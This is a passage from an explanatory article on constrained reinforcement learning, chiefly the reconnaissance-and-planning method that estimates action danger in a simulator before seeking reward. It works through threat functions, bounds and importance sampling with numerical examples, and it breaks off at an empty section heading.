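# Simulator-based planning for constrained reinforcement learning without constraint violations during learning

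## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a simulator adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent tries actions, observes the results, and shifts towards those that earned more, without being shown the right decisions. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of danger, such as the number of collisions, below a level that its designers fix in advance. This makes learning by trial difficult, because an agent that does not yet know which actions are dangerous may find out only by taking them. Simulator-based planning moves that part of the learning into a computer model of the environment, where a crash wastes only computing time.

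A driving task from *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (Maeda, Watahiki et al., 2019) illustrates the basic terms. An agent is trained to drive a lap of a two-dimensional circuit without hitting the wall. The *state* is the car's location, velocity and direction of movement. An *action* combines one of five steering choices with one of three acceleration choices, which makes 15 actions in all. The *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action. Here the car earns points for distance covered along the track, 1,250 for a full lap, and loses 200 for a collision. One attempt is an *episode*, and its length, 200 steps, is the *horizon* $T$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward at step $k$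 by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned on the last of the 200 steps counts for about 0.13.

Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, these pieces form a Markov decision process, "Markov" meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $d(s,a)$, never negative, for the danger of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a budget $c$. The agent must solve

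$$\max_{\pi} E_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^k r_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\beta^k d_k\right] \le c,$$

where $r_k$ and $d_k$ are the reward and cost at step $k$, and the expectation averages over the chance in both the policy and the environment. The cost has its own discount $\beta$, and the choice of it matters. At $\beta = 0.99$ a crash on the last step of the lap uses up only about an eighth of the budget that a crash on the first step does, so a designer who minds both equally wants $\beta$ close to 1.

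Separating cost from reward lets the designer state the safety requirement without reference to the task. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose cost represents collisions with obstacles and whose reward encourages it to reach a goal. An engineer and a regulator can debate a requirement such as "at most one crash in a hundred laps".

The budget applies to a whole policy, and it is not obvious how to turn it into a limit on single actions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a small example where a safe policy and an unsafe one begin with the same action in the same state. Only their later actions determine that the safe policy can usually return to the starting state while the unsafe one always ends in a trap. Steering towards the wall is likewise harmless if the car turns away on the next step. The threat function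 that Maeda and colleagues use to measure the danger of an action therefore always assumes some policy for the actions that follow.

### Three kinds of constraint and two moments

The constraint in the formula above limits the expected cumulative cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward. It suits harms that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy consumption must stay within its battery's capacity until it reaches a charging station. Because the constraint limits only the average, the car could satisfy it and still run flat on some trips.

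Where one accident is enough to ruin the whole project, a designer may prefer to limit the probability that any accident happens in the episode. Let $d_t$ be 1 if an accident occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The constraint then reads $P(\max_t d_t = 1) \le c$, a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues regard it as hard to solve directly, and many methods approach it through the inequality

$$P(\text{at least one accident}) \le E[\text{number of accidents}].$$

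If a car gets into trouble in one episode out of a hundred and then hits the wall five times, its accident probability is 0.01 and its expected number of accidents is 0.05. Because the expected number is never smaller than the probability, keeping the undiscounted expected number below $c$ also keeps the probability below $c$, but it rules out some policies that were safe enough.

The strictest kind of constraint, called an almost-sure constraint, requires the probability of an accident to be zero. It is equivalent to the expected-cost constraint with $c = 0$, because costs are never negative and so their average can be zero only if a positive cost has probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) relies on this equivalence and sets the cost threshold of every algorithm in its comparison to 0 to aim for almost-sure safety. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*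 (2023), several established methods could not earn a reasonable reward on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, when the threshold was lowered from the usual 25 to 0. Moldovan and Abbeel consider the almost-sure constraint too restrictive for most environments, because some very unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system.

A designer must also decide *when* the constraint applies, which the usual definition leaves open. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, calls a policy feasible if its expected cumulative cost does not exceed the threshold. This test can be applied to the finished policy alone or to every policy the agent uses while learning. Wachi and colleagues tabulate algorithms by whether their guarantees hold after convergence or during training too. Of the algorithms they list that handle the expected-cost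 constraint and learn by interacting with the environment, only DOPE has a guarantee during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the hardest combination, almost-sure constraints that hold even while the agent learns, with planetary exploration and healthcare as the motivating applications.

Evaluations that report only the final policy hide this difference. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) includes a measure that shows it, the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps the agent took in the environment. Two algorithms may arrive at equally safe policies but have very different cost rates.

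### A violation is not an accident

A *constraint violation* is the use of a policy whose expected cost, or accident probability, exceeds the budget. Learning without violations can still include *accidents*, which are single harmful events.

Suppose an agent with a budget of $c = 0.01$ accidents per episode needs 10,000 episodes to learn its task. If every policy it uses is exactly at the budget, the constraint holds throughout training, but the expected number of accidents is $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$. To keep the expected total to at most one, the designers need a budget of 0.0001 per episode, which is a hundred times stricter.

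A policy can also exceed its budget without having an accident. A policy with an accident probability of 0.05, five times the same budget, has a 60 per cent chance of completing ten independent episodes without one. A short record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that a policy is within its budget. The number of real episodes also matters as much as the budget for each, because halving the number of episodes an agent spends learning in the real world halves the expected number of accidents that a fixed budget allows.

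### Why trial and error gives no early protection

An untrained agent does not know what is dangerous, and standard exploration methods steer it towards whatever it has not yet tried. Moldovan and Abbeel attributed this problem to an assumption behind most theoretical guarantees for exploration, that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. This would make every mistake reversible, but it does not hold for most physical systems, which tend to break before any reasonable amount of exploration has taken place. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly does not recover on its own.

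Algorithms that take cost into account go through the same phase. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, compared six common algorithms on tasks built from the video game Doom. In one task, Remedy Rush, the agent gathers health items and incurs a cost of 1 for each harmful item it picks up. On the easiest level, an algorithm that ignores cost was picking up about 52 harmful items per episode by the end of training. PPOPID, which adjusts the weight it gives to cost as training proceeds, finished at 4.9 and was the most consistent of the six at meeting its budgets. Yet maps of the PPOPID agent's movements during training show that it first moved randomly and often hit walls, then went through a greedy phase with high rewards and high costs, and became cautious only after that.

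The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises $r - \lambda d$ for some fixed weight $\lambda$. The penalty affects the agent only after the agent has incurred it, so even a very large $\lambda$ does not make a first crash less likely.

A fixed weight also does not reliably produce a safe policy in the end. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a weight sets the rate at which the objective trades off against the constraint, but does not determine what level the constraint will reach. In Remedy Rush, Tomilin and colleagues used a weight of 1 throughout. On the easiest level, the agent took 6.75 harmful items per episode, more than PPOPID did. On the hardest level, it took almost none but earned a reward of only 0.01, because it had almost stopped collecting anything.

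Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right solution to a constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x \le \epsilon$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution, $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, lies inside the interval, but the penalised objective $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ is concave there, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. For $\lambda < 1$ the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. For $\lambda > 1$ it is at 0, which over-satisfies the constraint and gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$. Convex problems do have a correct weight, but finding it requires a search. In one of their examples, a neural network that must have half of its parameters removed, the search took seven complete training runs. On a physical robot, each of those runs would start with a period of unsafe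 behaviour.

On the circuit, Maeda and colleagues tried penalties with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the future reward of each action. With no penalty beyond the 200 points already in the reward, the trained car crashed with probability 0.05. Adding a penalty of weight 200 raised that to 0.4. In a second task, Jam, the agent crosses a room among eight randomly moving obstacles. Its crash probability was 0.38 at a weight of 5 and 0.24 at a weight of 500, but the heavier penalty eliminated the reward. Maeda and colleagues were recommending a competing method, and better tuning might have improved the penalty results, though the difficulty of tuning is a large part of the objection to penalties.

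Lagrangian methods adapt the weight $\lambda$, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when the constraint is satisfied with room to spare, so the designer doesn't need repeated runs to tune it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend these methods for deep learning in general. Their drawback for an agent in the real world is that the weight typically starts at zero and grows only when the agent violates the constraint.

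### What a simulator permits

A simulator, or generative model, is a program that takes any state and action and returns a next state sampled from its model of the environment. Running it has no effect on the real world. A *rollout* is a simulated run of a policy from a chosen state.

With a simulator, an experimenter can start the agent in a chosen state and repeat an action from there. In Jam, for example, one can place the agent at full speed a short distance from an obstacle, without waiting for it to get there by itself, and try the same action a thousand times. The obstacles move at random, so a single attempt reveals little about the action, but a thousand give a usable estimate of how often it ends in a collision. Simulated collisions do no harm, so one can study the most dangerous states as much as the safe ones, even though a careful agent in the real world would hardly ever visit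 them. Reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded data is also harmless, as Wachi and colleagues note, but a recording covers only the actions that somebody took, while a simulator can also show the results of actions that nobody has dared to try.

Being able to choose the starting state matters most for rare accidents. If the danger of a certain kind of collision arises once in 100,000 drives, an agent that starts every episode at the depot will almost never encounter it. *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Maeda, Watahiki et al., 2021), the later conference version of the work, gives this as the main reason to use a simulator, which can sample rare and dangerous events preferentially.

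A simulator can also speed up training. Tomilin and colleagues report up to 50,000 steps per second on standard hardware. At that rate, the 10,000 training episodes of the earlier example, at 200 steps each, would take forty seconds, and the hundred expected accidents would all happen in software. Using the finished policy is still risky, since a car that drives 500 real laps at the budget of 0.01 faces five expected accidents. This all assumes that the simulator responds to actions as the real environment does. The difference between the two, called the sim-to-real gap, can make a policy that met its budget in simulation exceed it in reality.

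Researchers use simulators in three main ways, one of which is to measure danger beforehand. The reconnaissance-and-planning (RP) algorithm of Maeda and colleagues first estimates how dangerous each action is, ignoring reward, and then searches for reward using only the actions it estimated to be safe enough.

Another approach is model predictive control (MPC), an older family of methods from engineering. Before each decision, MPC simulates the outcomes of the available actions and takes the best one that appears safe. The agent cannot act until the simulation is finished, so it can look only a few steps ahead. Maeda and colleagues warn that this short view may lead the agent into a state where it can no longer avoid disaster.

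A simulator can also prepare a policy for further learning in the real environment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that begins with a conservative policy and a model of the environment that it learns from experience. SOOPER plans its exploration in a simulated environment built from that model, and ends a simulated run whenever the conservative policy would have to take over. In the real environment, the conservative policy does take over at such points, and the agent stays safe throughout learning if the assumptions of the paper's proof hold.

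## Estimating danger by reconnaissance in the simulator

Most algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning improve the policy in small steps and must check after each step that the new policy is still within the budget. Maeda and colleagues regard this check as the hard part of solving a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An exact check averages over all possible courses of an episode, and the number of these grows exponentially with the length of the episode and the number of randomly moving objects. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is an established method that searches for a better policy close to the current one. It repeats the check several dozen times on a simple task and several thousand times on a difficult one. Each check also needs a very large number of samples when the accident to avoid is rare.

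The RP algorithm estimates danger once, before it starts to maximize reward. It splits the CMDP into two ordinary Markov decision processes. The reconnaissance problem, or R-MDP, keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and cost $d$ of the original task but drops the reward. Solving it produces a threat function, which assigns a level of danger to every action in every state. The planning problem, or P-MDP, restores the reward and restricts the agent to actions whose threat is at or below a fixed threshold.

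Reconnaissance doesn't use the reward, so designers can reuse the threat function when the reward changes. If the owners of a warehouse robot reward it for speed instead of distance, the same movements still lead to collisions, and the owners only need to solve the planning problem again. A change in the robot's brakes or in the definition of a collision would require new reconnaissance.

### The threat function and its recursions

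Let $\eta$ be a baseline policy, the policy that is assumed to take over after the action under examination. The threat of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ is

$$\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a) = E_\eta\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\beta^{k-t} d_k \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right],$$

where $d_{t+1}$ is the cost of the action taken at step $t$. The agent takes action $a$, whatever $\eta$ would have preferred, then follows $\eta$ until the end of the episode, and the threat is the expected total cost. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a close counterpart in the action-value function, or Q-function, which gives the expected future reward of an action. (Maeda and colleagues write the discount as $\beta^k$, counted from the start of the episode, but the recursion in their proofs needs a discount counted from the present step, as here.)

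Computing the sum directly would mean following every possible future to its end. A recursion avoids this by expressing the threat at one step through the threat at the next:

$$\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a) = \beta\left(d(s,a) + E\left[\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_{t+1}(s',a')\right]\right).$$

The simulator supplies the next state $s'$ and the baseline policy supplies the next action $a'$. Nothing follows the last action of the episode, so its threat is $\beta d(s,a)$, and one can compute the earlier threats by working backwards to the first step.

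For a limit on the probability of an accident, the threat is the probability that at least one accident happens from now on. Let $p(s,a)$ be the chance that the present action causes one immediately. Then

$$\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a) = p(s,a) + \bigl(1-p(s,a)\bigr)\,E\left[\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_{t+1}(s',a') \mid \text{no accident yet}\right].$$

Suppose an action has a 0.02 chance of causing a crash immediately, and otherwise leads to positions from which the baseline policy crashes with an average probability of 0.1. The threat is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.118$. The factor 0.98 prevents the recursion from counting a second crash after a first. This makes a large difference over a long episode. At a constant risk of 0.01 per step, the expected number of crashes in 200 steps is 2, which can't be a probability, while the recursion gives $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$.

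Both versions depend on the time as well as the state, since fewer remaining steps leave fewer chances to crash. They also depend heavily on the baseline. If a car steers towards a nearby wall, the threat is close to 0 under a baseline that brakes in time and close to 1 under one that holds its course.

### Choosing the baseline policy

The algorithm allows two ways to obtain $\eta$. The more ambitious is to search for the policy with the least threat. In the recursion, this means replacing the average over the baseline's next action with the minimum:

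$$\mathscr{T}^{*}_t(s,a) = \beta\left(d(s,a) + E\left[\min_{a'}\mathscr{T}^{*}_{t+1}(s',a')\right]\right).$$

This is a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent minimises cost instead of maximising reward, so existing methods apply. Maeda and colleagues recommend this option wherever it is feasible, because a safer baseline can leave the agent more freedom when it later seeks reward. They describe a 2018 method for autonomous driving by Bouton and colleagues as the closest to their own. That method also evaluates an action by the best policy that could follow it, and keeps the action if that policy would satisfy the constraint with high enough probability.

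Designers can also use the minimum threat to check whether a task is possible. If even the safest policy has an expected cost above the budget from the starting state, no policy meets the constraint, and the designers have to change the task or the budget. Maeda and colleagues met a similar problem in Jam, the room of moving obstacles, where in some situations the agent could not avoid a collision whatever it did. To make the task reasonably solvable, they added safety zones in three corners of the room. Obstacles disappear when they enter these zones.

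Finding the safest policy can be as hard as the original problem, however, and for both Jam and the driving circuit Maeda and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation. They instead fixed a simple baseline in advance and only measured its threat. Reconnaissance then becomes supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Each rollout supplies one example. The input is the starting state and first action, and the answer is 1 if the baseline went on to crash and 0 if it did not. If a network fits these answers well on average, it predicts the probability of a crash. The answers stay correct throughout training because the baseline never changes, whereas in a search for the safest policy, every improvement to the policy changes the threat the network has to predict.

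A fixed baseline makes actions look more dangerous than they need be, since no baseline has a lower threat than the safest one. The baseline in the 2019 experiments drove almost at random. At each step it kept its course with probability 0.6 and turned left or right with probability 0.2 each. Separately, it accelerated or braked with probability 0.2 each. Suppose such a car would hit the wall after three more steps straight ahead. A careful driver would turn or brake, so the minimum threat is zero. The random driver steers straight for all three steps with probability $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$, and if its speed stays the same, the threat is at least that high. An agent that relies on this estimate will keep further from walls than a good driver would, so it loses some reward but errs on the side of caution.

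### The 2019 training data

To train the threat functions for Jam and the circuit, Maeda and colleagues sampled 100,000 starting states and simulated 10,000 five-step rollouts from each. That is five billion simulated steps, as many as in 25 million laps of the circuit. A physical car could not have driven that many, even if crashes did no damage. At 50,000 steps per second, the top speed reported for the Doom simulator in *HASARD*, the simulation would take about 28 hours.

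Maeda and colleagues used 10,000 rollouts per state to average out chance, but these had to cover all 15 combinations of steering and acceleration. If they had divided the rollouts equally, each action would have had about 667, and an action with a true threat of 0.001 would often have shown no crash. The network makes up for some of this by learning from similar states together, but its estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate for the rarest accidents.

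They trained one network to predict collisions with a fixed point and another to predict collisions with a moving obstacle. The fixed-point network has layers of 100 and 50 units, followed by 15 outputs, one for the threat of each action. The moving-obstacle network has three layers of 500 units before its 15 outputs. A moving obstacle is harder to predict because it can turn or change speed at random, and its velocity matters as well as the agent's.

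Five steps is short compared with a lap of 200, and a crash on the sixth step or later adds nothing to the estimated threat. For walls, five steps was probably long enough, given the car's speed and braking in the simulation. The car moves at most 0.1 units per step and can cut its speed by 0.02 with each step, so it can stop from top speed in five steps, within about 0.3 units. Five steps at top speed would carry it 0.5 units, so a wall too far away to show up in the rollouts is also far enough away for the car to stop. A heavy lorry with weak brakes would need longer rollouts. So would a robot that can enter a dead end long before it hits anything, because a five-step rollout would end before the collision.

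### Adding up the danger from separate obstacles

Each of these networks handles a single object to keep the state small, although the agent in Jam has eight obstacles around it. If each moving thing needs two numbers for its position, one for its speed and one for its direction, then the agent and eight obstacles need 36 numbers, while the agent and one obstacle need eight. With only ten possible values for each number, there are $10^{36}$ states in the first case and $10^{8}$ in the second.

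Maeda and colleagues get from one obstacle to many through a basic rule of probability. Let $S_n$ be the event that the agent hits obstacle $n$. Just as the probability of an accident cannot exceed the expected number of accidents, the probability of a collision cannot exceed the expected number of obstacles hit, which is the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$P(S_1 \text{ or } S_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } S_N) \le \sum_{n=1}^{N} P(S_n).$$

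This inequality, the union bound, holds whether or not the collisions are independent. But each $P(S_n)$ still refers to a room with all the obstacles in it, and the networks learn from simulations with only one. To replace the first with the second, Maeda and colleagues need two assumptions. The baseline policy must choose its actions from the agent's own state alone, without reacting to the obstacles, and each obstacle must move independently of the others once the agent's state is given. Then removing the other obstacles changes neither the agent's path nor that of obstacle $n$, and

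$$\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a) \le \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathscr{T}^{\eta,n}_t\bigl(s^{(o)}, s^{(n)}, a\bigr),$$

where $s^{(o)}$ is the state of the agent, $s^{(n)}$ is the state of obstacle $n$, and $\mathscr{T}^{\eta,n}$ is the threat when no other obstacle is present.

The result can fail without the first assumption. For example, suppose a baseline driver swerves left to avoid a van and hits a cyclist. In a simulation with only the cyclist, the driver has no van to avoid, so they drive straight and hit nothing. In a simulation with only the van, the driver swerves into an empty lane. Both threats are zero, and so is their sum, although a collision is certain when the van and the cyclist are both present.

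The random baseline meets this condition because its actions don't depend on its surroundings. The policy with the least threat normally does not, since it has to respond to obstacles to avoid them. The crude baseline chosen in 2019 therefore saved computing time and also made the sum over obstacles a valid upper limit, which it would not have been for a baseline that dodged. A policy that always brakes in a straight line would also meet the condition, because it depends only on the agent's own speed, and it would probably give lower threats near walls than random driving does.

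The assumption about the obstacles fits Jam, where each obstacle moves at random. It fits road traffic less well, though Maeda and colleagues give driving in heavy motorway traffic as an example of facing many hazards at once. When one car brakes, the car behind it brakes or changes lane, and a simulation that contains only the second car will not include this reaction.

Even where the assumptions hold, the sum can be too large to be useful. Suppose there are eight obstacles and the collisions are independent. If each obstacle has a threat of 0.001, the sum is 0.008, almost exactly the true probability of a collision. If each has a threat of 0.2, the sum is 1.6, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability, while the true probability is 0.83. In a crowded room, the estimate may therefore exceed the threshold for every action, including some that are acceptable.

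The sum overestimates the danger most when the same movement would cause several of the collisions. Maeda and colleagues treated a wall as a set of fixed points so that one network could handle a circuit of any shape. Neighbouring points on a wall lie in the path of the same out-of-control car. Suppose 20 points each have a threat of 0.05 and the same rollouts hit all of them. The true threat is 0.05, but the sum is 1. Using 40 points for the same wall would double the sum. The true probability always lies between the largest single threat and the sum, so if these two values are far apart, the estimate may be far too cautious.

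In maps of the trained threat function, the dangerous area around an object changes shape with the object's speed and direction. Engineers have long used similar maps, called risk potentials, to steer vehicles around obstacles, but Maeda and colleagues point out that most of these define risk by rules of thumb. They also compare the threat function with time to collision, a driver-assistance measure that considers movement along only one dimension.

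The 2021 conference version by Maeda and colleagues includes an approximate form of the RP algorithm that makes the R-MDP considerably easier to solve. In the 2019 experiments, the hand-picked baseline and the separate treatment of each obstacle also made it easier to solve.

### Sampling rare accidents on purpose

All these estimates depend on rollouts that contain accidents. If a certain kind of collision happens once in 100,000 ordinary episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100,000 simulated episodes will include none. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2019) showed that this is a problem for existing agents. Plain random sampling can miss an agent's failures entirely, and in some cases using as much computation for testing as for training was not enough to find them.

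This is why the 2021 version of the RP algorithm oversamples dangerous events when training its threat function. The simplest way to do this in any simulator is to start more rollouts near hazards.

Such a choice does not in itself distort the threat, which is the probability of an accident *given* a particular state and action. If 300 of 10,000 rollouts from a state end in a crash, the estimate is 0.03 however seldom the agent visits that state. The choice of starting states determines where the network has enough examples to be accurate. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) studied how to learn safety constraints relative to a given control policy. They concluded that such constraints can be wrong in many places and still keep the system safe, provided they exclude a certain critical set of the actions that lead to failure. Something similar applies to threat. If the threshold is 0.01, it makes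 no difference whether the network estimates a threat of 0.6 or 0.9, but an estimate of 0.005 in place of 0.02 lets a dangerous action through. The most valuable starting states are therefore likely to be those near the threshold, and many of them will look fairly harmless.

This freedom is limited because the network's input must include everything that affects the danger. If the input includes an obstacle's position but not its direction, and the experimenter mostly simulates obstacles heading for the agent, the network will overestimate the threat of every obstacle at that distance, including those moving away. The accident rate of a whole policy also depends on where the rollouts start. A policy that crashes in 30 per cent of rollouts started beside a wall may crash in a far smaller share of ordinary laps.

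An experimenter can also interfere with what happens *during* a rollout, for instance by making obstacles turn towards the agent more often. The raw proportion of crashes is then wrong for every state, and the estimate needs reweighting. Let $p(h)$ be the natural probability of a rollout $h$ and $q(h)$ its probability after the change. The correct threat is

$$P_p(\text{accident}) = E_{h\sim q}\left[\frac{p(h)}{q(h)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{accident in } h\}\right],$$

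where the last factor is 1 for a rollout with an accident and 0 otherwise. Each accident counts for less in proportion to how much the experimenter increased its probability.

Suppose an obstacle suddenly swerves at the agent in one rollout out of 1,000, half of these swerves end in a collision, and nothing else causes one. The threat is then 0.0005. On average, 10,000 ordinary rollouts would produce only five collisions, and the estimate would typically be off by about 45 per cent. If the simulator instead produces a swerve in one rollout out of ten, the same number of rollouts will produce about 500 collisions. The raw proportion, 0.05, is a hundred times too high, but weighting each collision by $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$ brings the estimate back to about 0.0005, with a typical error of about 4 per cent.

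This technique is called importance sampling, and it is also useful outside robotics. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies it to rare outputs of language models and finds that it gives better estimates than plain sampling. Importance sampling can be unreliable if the altered simulator makes some other kind of accident less likely than normal. Those accidents then carry large weights, so the estimate jumps whenever one appears and is too low when none does. If the altered simulator never produces them, reweighting cannot account for them.

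For events that are too rare to sample, or too difficult to reproduce, there is the option of writing them into the learning rule. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, assume that with a small probability $\kappa$ an attacker takes control at the next step and chooses the worst action available. When their agent updates its estimate of future reward, it values the next state at

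$$(1-\kappa)\max_a Q(s',a) + \kappa \min_a Q(s',a),$$

where $Q$ is the action-value function. Suppose the best action beside a cliff is worth 10 and the worst, driving over the edge, is worth $-200$. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the position is worth $9.9 - 2 = 7.9$. A position further inland, where the best action is worth 9 and the worst 5, comes to 8.96. The agent learns to prefer the inland route without ever having gone over the cliff because of an attack.

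The same idea would work for threat, except that the worst action would be the one with the highest threat. The designer must know, or guess, how often control will fail and what will happen when it does. Klima and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy for the assumed failures, and in their experiments it tolerated small errors in that assumption.

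## From estimated danger to a set of safe policies

Reconnaissance gives every action in every state a threat, the danger of taking that action and then following the baseline policy $\eta$. To turn these numbers into a rule, Maeda and colleagues fix a threshold $x$ and call an action *secure* if its threat never exceeds it:

$$A_x(s) = \left\{a : \mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a) \le x \text{ for every step } t\right\}.$$

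The agent may choose freely among the secure actions in its current state, or mix them at random. If no action is secure, as may happen when a car is skidding towards a wall, the agent must take the action with the least threat. These rules define a set of policies. If $x$ is low enough, every policy in the set stays within the budget $c$, so the agent can search the set for a high-reward policy without testing each one for safety.

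### Why acceptable actions add up

Setting $x = c$ can let the agent exceed the budget. The threat of an action is calculated as if the baseline takes over immediately afterwards, but a reward-seeking agent chooses again at the next step. Suppose the baseline is perfectly safe and a shortcut has an accident probability of 0.01. With a budget of 0.01, the agent can take one shortcut per episode. If it takes a shortcut at each of ten steps, its accident probability is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$, almost ten times the budget, even though each action passed the test.

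*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two decisions. In each of two states the agent chooses between two actions, and the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.3. One combination of choices reaches it with probability 0.36. The other three combinations are safe, so each action is acceptable if the agent makes the right choice in the other state. A list of allowed actions for each state cannot express this condition. If the lists include all four actions, the agent can choose the unsafe combination. If they leave out any one action, they also rule out a safe policy.

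Maeda and colleagues set $x$ so low that even the worst combination of secure actions stays within the budget, although this rules out some safe policies.

### The bound and its proof

Let $\pi$ be any policy that follows the rules above, and let

$$e_t(s,a) = \mathscr{T}^{\pi}_t(s,a) - \mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a)$$

be the extra threat of continuing with $\pi$ instead of the baseline after action $a$. Both threats include the same immediate cost, which cancels. What remains is the difference from the next state $s'$ onwards:

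$$e_t(s,a) = \beta E\left[E_\pi[\mathscr{T}^{\pi}_{t+1}(s',a')] - E_\eta[\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_{t+1}(s',a')]\right].$$

Adding and subtracting $E_\pi[\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_{t+1}(s',a')]$ splits this into two parts:

$$e_t(s,a) = \beta E\left[E_\pi[e_{t+1}(s',a')] + g_{t+1}(s')\right], \qquad g_t(s) = E_\pi[\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a)] - E_\eta[\mathscr{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a)].$$

The term $g_t(s)$ measures how much danger departing from the baseline for a single step adds. It compares taking one action from $\pi$ and then following the baseline with following the baseline throughout.

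In a state with secure actions, $\pi$ uses only those, so its average threat is at most $x$. The baseline's average threat is at least zero, because costs are never negative. Hence $g_t(s) \le x$. In a state with no secure action, $\pi$ takes the least threatening one, and the least of several numbers cannot exceed their average, so $g_t(s) \le 0$. In both cases

$$e_t(s,a) \le \beta\left(E[e_{t+1}(s',a')] + x\right).$$

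Nothing follows the last action, so $e_{T-1} = 0$. One step earlier the extra threat is at most $\beta x$, another step earlier it is at most $(\beta + \beta^2)x$, and at the start of the episode it is at most $(\beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^{T-1})x$. If the first action is secure, its own threat adds at most $x$. The total expected cost of $\pi$ is therefore at most $x(1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{T-1})$, and it stays within the budget if

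$$x = \frac{c}{1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{T-1}}.$$

Without discounting, this is $c/T$. For a limit on accident probability, the probability of no accident so far replaces $\beta$ in the recursion. That probability is at most 1, so $c/T$ is again low enough.

On the 200-step circuit with $c = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.00005 without discounting and about 0.000115 with $\beta = 0.99$. The undiscounted threshold approaches zero as the episode grows longer. Maeda and colleagues point out that it must, because an accident with a fixed positive probability at each step will eventually occur.

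Discounting must start at the present step, as in the proof, not at the start of the episode, as in the 2019 paper's definition of threat. With $\beta = 0.99$, discounting from the start of the episode would shrink the threat of an action at step 100 to about 37 per cent of its value. The same $x$ would then allow more dangerous actions late in the episode, and the bound on total cost over 200 steps would rise to 2.3 times the budget.

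### A task with two lanes

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten moves along a road with a slow lane and a fast lane, and its accident probability must not exceed 0.01. The threshold is $0.01/10 = 0.001$. The baseline stays in the slow lane, where the accident probability is 0.0001 per move. Its accident probability over ten moves is just under 0.001, so it meets the threshold.

The fast lane has an accident probability of 0.002 per step. That is already above the threshold, so the rule forbids the fast lane at every step. Yet a robot that used it for four steps and the slow lane for six would have a total accident probability of

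$$1 - 0.998^4 \times 0.9999^6 \approx 0.0086,$$

which is within the budget. Only a fifth fast step would exceed it. The rule has to be this strict because it judges each step without knowing what the robot will do at the others, and ten fast steps would have an accident probability of about 0.02.

Now suppose that engineers make the slow lane ten times safer, with an accident probability of 0.00001 per step. An overtaking manoeuvre with a risk of 0.0009, followed by nine steps in the new slow lane, has a threat of about 0.00099, so the rule admits it. With the old slow lane, the threat would have been about 0.0018. The manoeuvre itself is as risky as before, but the robot now has a safer policy to fall back on. If the robot overtakes at every step, its accident probability is about 0.009, which is still within the budget.

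The rule is therefore very conservative in one case but uses nine tenths of the budget in the other. Maeda and colleagues note that some environments and policies reach their general bound exactly. A designer who wants a higher threshold therefore needs to know more about the policy or the environment.

One such piece of knowledge is how often the policy departs from the baseline. Let $z$ be the largest share of probability that $\pi$ moves away from the baseline's choices in any state. The price of each departure falls from $x$ to $zx$, and the threshold rises to

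$$x = \frac{c}{1 + (T-1)z}.$$

If the robot takes the fast lane with probability 0.1 at each step and the old slow lane otherwise, then $z = 0.1$ and the threshold is about 0.0053. The fast lane's threat at the start is 0.0029, which is below the threshold, so it becomes a secure action. The same calculation allows any probability up to about 0.27. But the robot must choose at random, so it cannot save the fast lane for the steps where speed matters most.

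### What the guarantee assumes

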